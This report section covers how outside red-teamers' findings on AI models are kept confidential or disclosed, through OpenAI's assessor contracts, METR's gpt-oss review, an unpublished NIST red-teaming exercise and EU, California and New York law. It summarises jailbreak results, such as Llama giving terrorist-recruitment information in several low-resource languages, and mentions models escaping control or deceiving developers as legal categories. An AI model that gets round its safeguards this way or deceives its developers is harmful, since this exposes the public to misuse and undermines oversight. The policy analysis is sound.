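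OpenAI had no legal duty to answer Labenz's questions, but companies sometimes answer outsiders anyway. OpenAI told METR which of METR's recommendations on gpt-oss it had adopted, and Anthropic met its election experts after each round of testing. Both companies had planned these exchanges as part of the work. Testers without such an arrangement depend on someone having time to reply.

### What the contracts keep confidential

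A tester who gets no reply might want to publish the finding. In November 2025 OpenAI published excerpts from its agreements with outside organisations and people who assess models before release. The table summarises these excerpts. An individual doctor or lawyer on a red team may have different terms.

| Question | Terms in the published excerpts |
|---|---|
| What is confidential? | Unreleased models and their outputs, the assessor's work for OpenAI, other non-public information about the company, and the agreement itself |
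| What counts as unreleased? | Any model, version or snapshot that the public cannot use on the date the assessor proposes to publish |
| What may the assessor publish? | Non-commercial research or educational work that does not reveal confidential information, unless OpenAI has given written permission in advance |
| Who approves publication? | OpenAI, in writing, before the assessor publishes |
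| When does the duty lapse? | Two years after the disclosure of the information, except for trade secrets, which stay confidential for as long as they remain secret |
| What else is exempt? | Information that is already public, that the assessor already had, or that came lawfully from someone else; a court or a law can also require disclosure |

The excerpts use different names for the parties, so they probably come from more than one contract. The two-year limit may not apply to an assessor bound by the approval rule.

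The definition of an unreleased model matters most for tracing a finding. Suppose the family doctor works under these terms and finds the calcium error in March, in an early version that OpenAI never releases. When the finished model comes out in June, her conversation is still confidential because the public cannot use the version that produced it.

One excerpt exempts academic work based on a publicly available version. She could therefore repeat the question in the public app and publish the answer in a medical journal. Readers would learn that the chatbot makes the error, but not that she had warned OpenAI three months before release. She might be free to tell them two years later, but by then OpenAI would probably have replaced the model.

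Doctors who don't work with the company can publish without its permission. The Mount Sinai team published its study of ChatGPT Health in full because it had tested a public product. But patients were already using that product, so the study came too late to influence the launch. Under terms like OpenAI's, testers who can warn a company before release need its permission to make their warnings public.

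### What OpenAI removed from METR's review

METR's review of gpt-oss shows how these terms work in practice. METR had signed a non-disclosure agreement and had to submit its post to OpenAI for approval. OpenAI asked it to remove one reference to differences between the published paper and an earlier draft, which METR had mentioned when discussing how OpenAI responded to its request for clear capability criteria. OpenAI considers the content of such drafts confidential.

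METR complied and disclosed the removal in a footnote. It said that the review had not changed its conclusions. The published post still contains METR's complaint about the missing criteria, which is good evidence that OpenAI did not use its power of approval to suppress criticism.

Even so, the deleted passage was the kind of evidence outsiders need. Readers could have compared a draft from before the recommendations with the final paper to see what OpenAI changed afterward. Now they have to rely on METR's summary, and METR can't show them the draft.

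Ahmad and colleagues at OpenAI conclude that companies should combine red teaming with "externally specified thresholds" and ways to hold someone accountable for the risks that testers discover. An external threshold would let someone other than the company define which result requires action, which would go further than the undisclosed internal thresholds OpenAI mentioned to METR.

As a compromise, METR suggested that companies that need to revise their thresholds could show each update to the public or to outside reviewers before running any evaluation that uses it. A company could then change a threshold for good reasons, but not quietly after seeing a model's score.

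### Dangerous information and trade secrets

Companies have legitimate reasons for keeping some findings private. Ahmad and colleagues warn that publishing a little-known jailbreak could help people misuse a model, so they recommend strict control over such information and responsible disclosure. CSET adds that companies want to protect proprietary data, and that describing how they look for security weaknesses also carries risks.

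OpenAI argues that non-disclosure agreements let it share more with assessors, such as models with fewer safeguards or a model's private reasoning. It says it reviews the assessors' publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy, and never makes payment depend on the result.

Organisations differ widely in how much they keep secret. Carnegie Mellon University's *Supporting NIST's Development of Guidelines on Red Teaming for Generative AI* (2024) notes that some had published specific examples of risky behaviour and others had judged their findings "too sensitive". Secrecy is easier to justify for findings about nuclear risks than for findings about invented names in Farsi.

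A company can usually report what it did about a dangerous finding without revealing the finding itself. OpenAI published counts of its biologists' submissions about ChatGPT agent without revealing how to build anything. Publishing the number of problems it fixed would not have helped an attacker either.

### The American study that nobody published

Governments can also withhold findings. In October 2024, a red-teaming exercise was held at CAMLIS, a security conference in Arlington, Virginia. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) says Humane Intelligence organised the exercise with a US government partner, which the paper does not name. The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*, a summary of a WIRED investigation, says the exercise was part of a programme of the National Institute of Standards and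 Technology (NIST), a federal agency.

The organisers first held an online round for adults living in the United States. They invited lawyers, ethicists and policymakers as well as engineers, and 457 people enrolled. Participants tried to make three language models fail at everyday tasks, for example by getting a meal planner to give harmful food advice. The organisers then chose testers for Arlington from the 30 highest scorers.

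In *Red Teaming 2*, a post on a Williams College website, one tester with a doctorate in the humanities described breaking models with ordinary language and meeting engineers from Microsoft and Meta. The organisers selected participants by score rather than profession, so the group only partly resembled the panels of doctors or lawyers that companies recruit.

In Arlington, two teams tested systems from four organisations, including Meta's Llama and a Synthesia tool that makes videos with artificial presenters. According to The Decoder, they found 139 new ways to get round the systems' safeguards. Llama, for instance, gave information about joining terrorist groups when asked in Russian, Marathi, Telugu or Gujarati. The testers also assessed whether NIST's official list of AI risks was a useful guide for red teaming, and some of its categories turned out to be too vague to use.

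The testers wrote a report, but the government never published it. The humanities scholar confirmed this in *unofficial publication* (2025), noted that it was January 2025, and invited readers to "draw your own conclusions". People familiar with the matter told WIRED that officials wanted to avoid conflict with the incoming Trump administration. A former NIST employee said that publishing such work was already very difficult under President Biden. NIST and the Department of Commerce declined to comment, so the political explanation rests on unnamed sources.

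A comparison with Singapore makes that explanation more plausible. Humane Intelligence also worked on Singapore's test of cultural bias in the same few months, and Singapore's government published the results. This suggests that the difference lay with the government partners.

The findings may still have done some good, because company representatives attended the Arlington exercise and could have taken the testers' methods back to their engineers. But without the report, outsiders cannot tell which system each of the 139 methods affected or test whether that method still works. In July 2025 the Trump administration published an AI plan that called for much the same kind of testing.

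### What the law requires

By late 2026, the European Union, California and New York had adopted rules on what AI companies must disclose about testing. The rules apply to developers of the most powerful models and focus on very severe risks.

Singh and colleagues explain that the EU's AI Act, adopted in May 2024, requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to disclose their adversarial testing measures. Companies can show that they comply with the Act by following a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025. A company that signs the code's safety chapter agrees to send the EU's AI Office a report on each such model. The report should include any available reports from independent external evaluators, as far as confidentiality allows, or explain why the company did not use any. The public may receive only a summary, and only where one is needed to assess or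 reduce systemic risks. The Act's timetable allowed the European Commission to begin enforcing its rules for these models in August 2026.

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2025), the law requires companies to publish a transparency report by the time they release a new or substantially modified frontier model. Companies with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved". The text of the law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), allows companies to put all this in a system card.

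New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 and signed an amended version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Skadden warned in *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026) that the Justice Department might challenge it.

Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes the transparency reports in California and New York as identical. The wording on companies' broader safety frameworks differs slightly. California asks a large developer to describe how it "approaches" using outside assessors, while the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), the amendment as introduced, asks it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" using them.

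| | EU code of practice | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in early December 2026 | Voluntary, supporting a binding law | In force | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| What the public learns about outside testing | Possibly a summary of the company's report | A summary of how far outside evaluators were involved | The same as in California |
| What the company may leave out | Details that would weaken safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information | Trade secrets and details that could harm cybersecurity, public safety or national security | The same as in California |
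| Must the company answer each finding? | No | No | No |

The American requirement is easy to meet because neither state's law defines "third-party evaluator" or requires companies to disclose the number of findings. A company could arguably comply by writing that outside biologists had tested the model for two weeks and that it had considered their results. Both laws also require companies to give the public a way to contact them, but their disclosure rules do not require companies to reply.

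These laws don't cover most findings from doctors, lawyers and regional experts. Both states define a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight, or a model that escapes control. The calcium error would not qualify even if it harmed thousands of patients, because each would be harmed in a separate incident.

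A biologist's findings are more likely to be relevant, but she usually could not report them to the state as a "critical safety incident". That term covers actual harm, certain thefts and losses of control that injure people, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer. A test showing that a model could help someone build a weapon does not qualify, because nobody has built the weapon yet.

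The laws give outsiders some protection against false reassurance. A company may not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, unless it acts reasonably and in good faith. If biologists found that a model helped substantially with weapons, the company would take a legal risk by announcing that they had found nothing serious. When a company removes information from a published document, it must describe, as far as it safely can, what kind of information it removed and why. It must also keep the full version for five years, so investigators could compare the two.

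MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* reports that New York's Department of Financial Services may consider additional reporting or publication requirements. The original AI safety bill would have made large developers hire third-party auditors, but legislators removed that requirement. A later state Senate bill would have the state regulate third-party verifiers. An auditor with access to a company's records could compare what testers reported with what engineers changed, which nobody can do from a system card alone.
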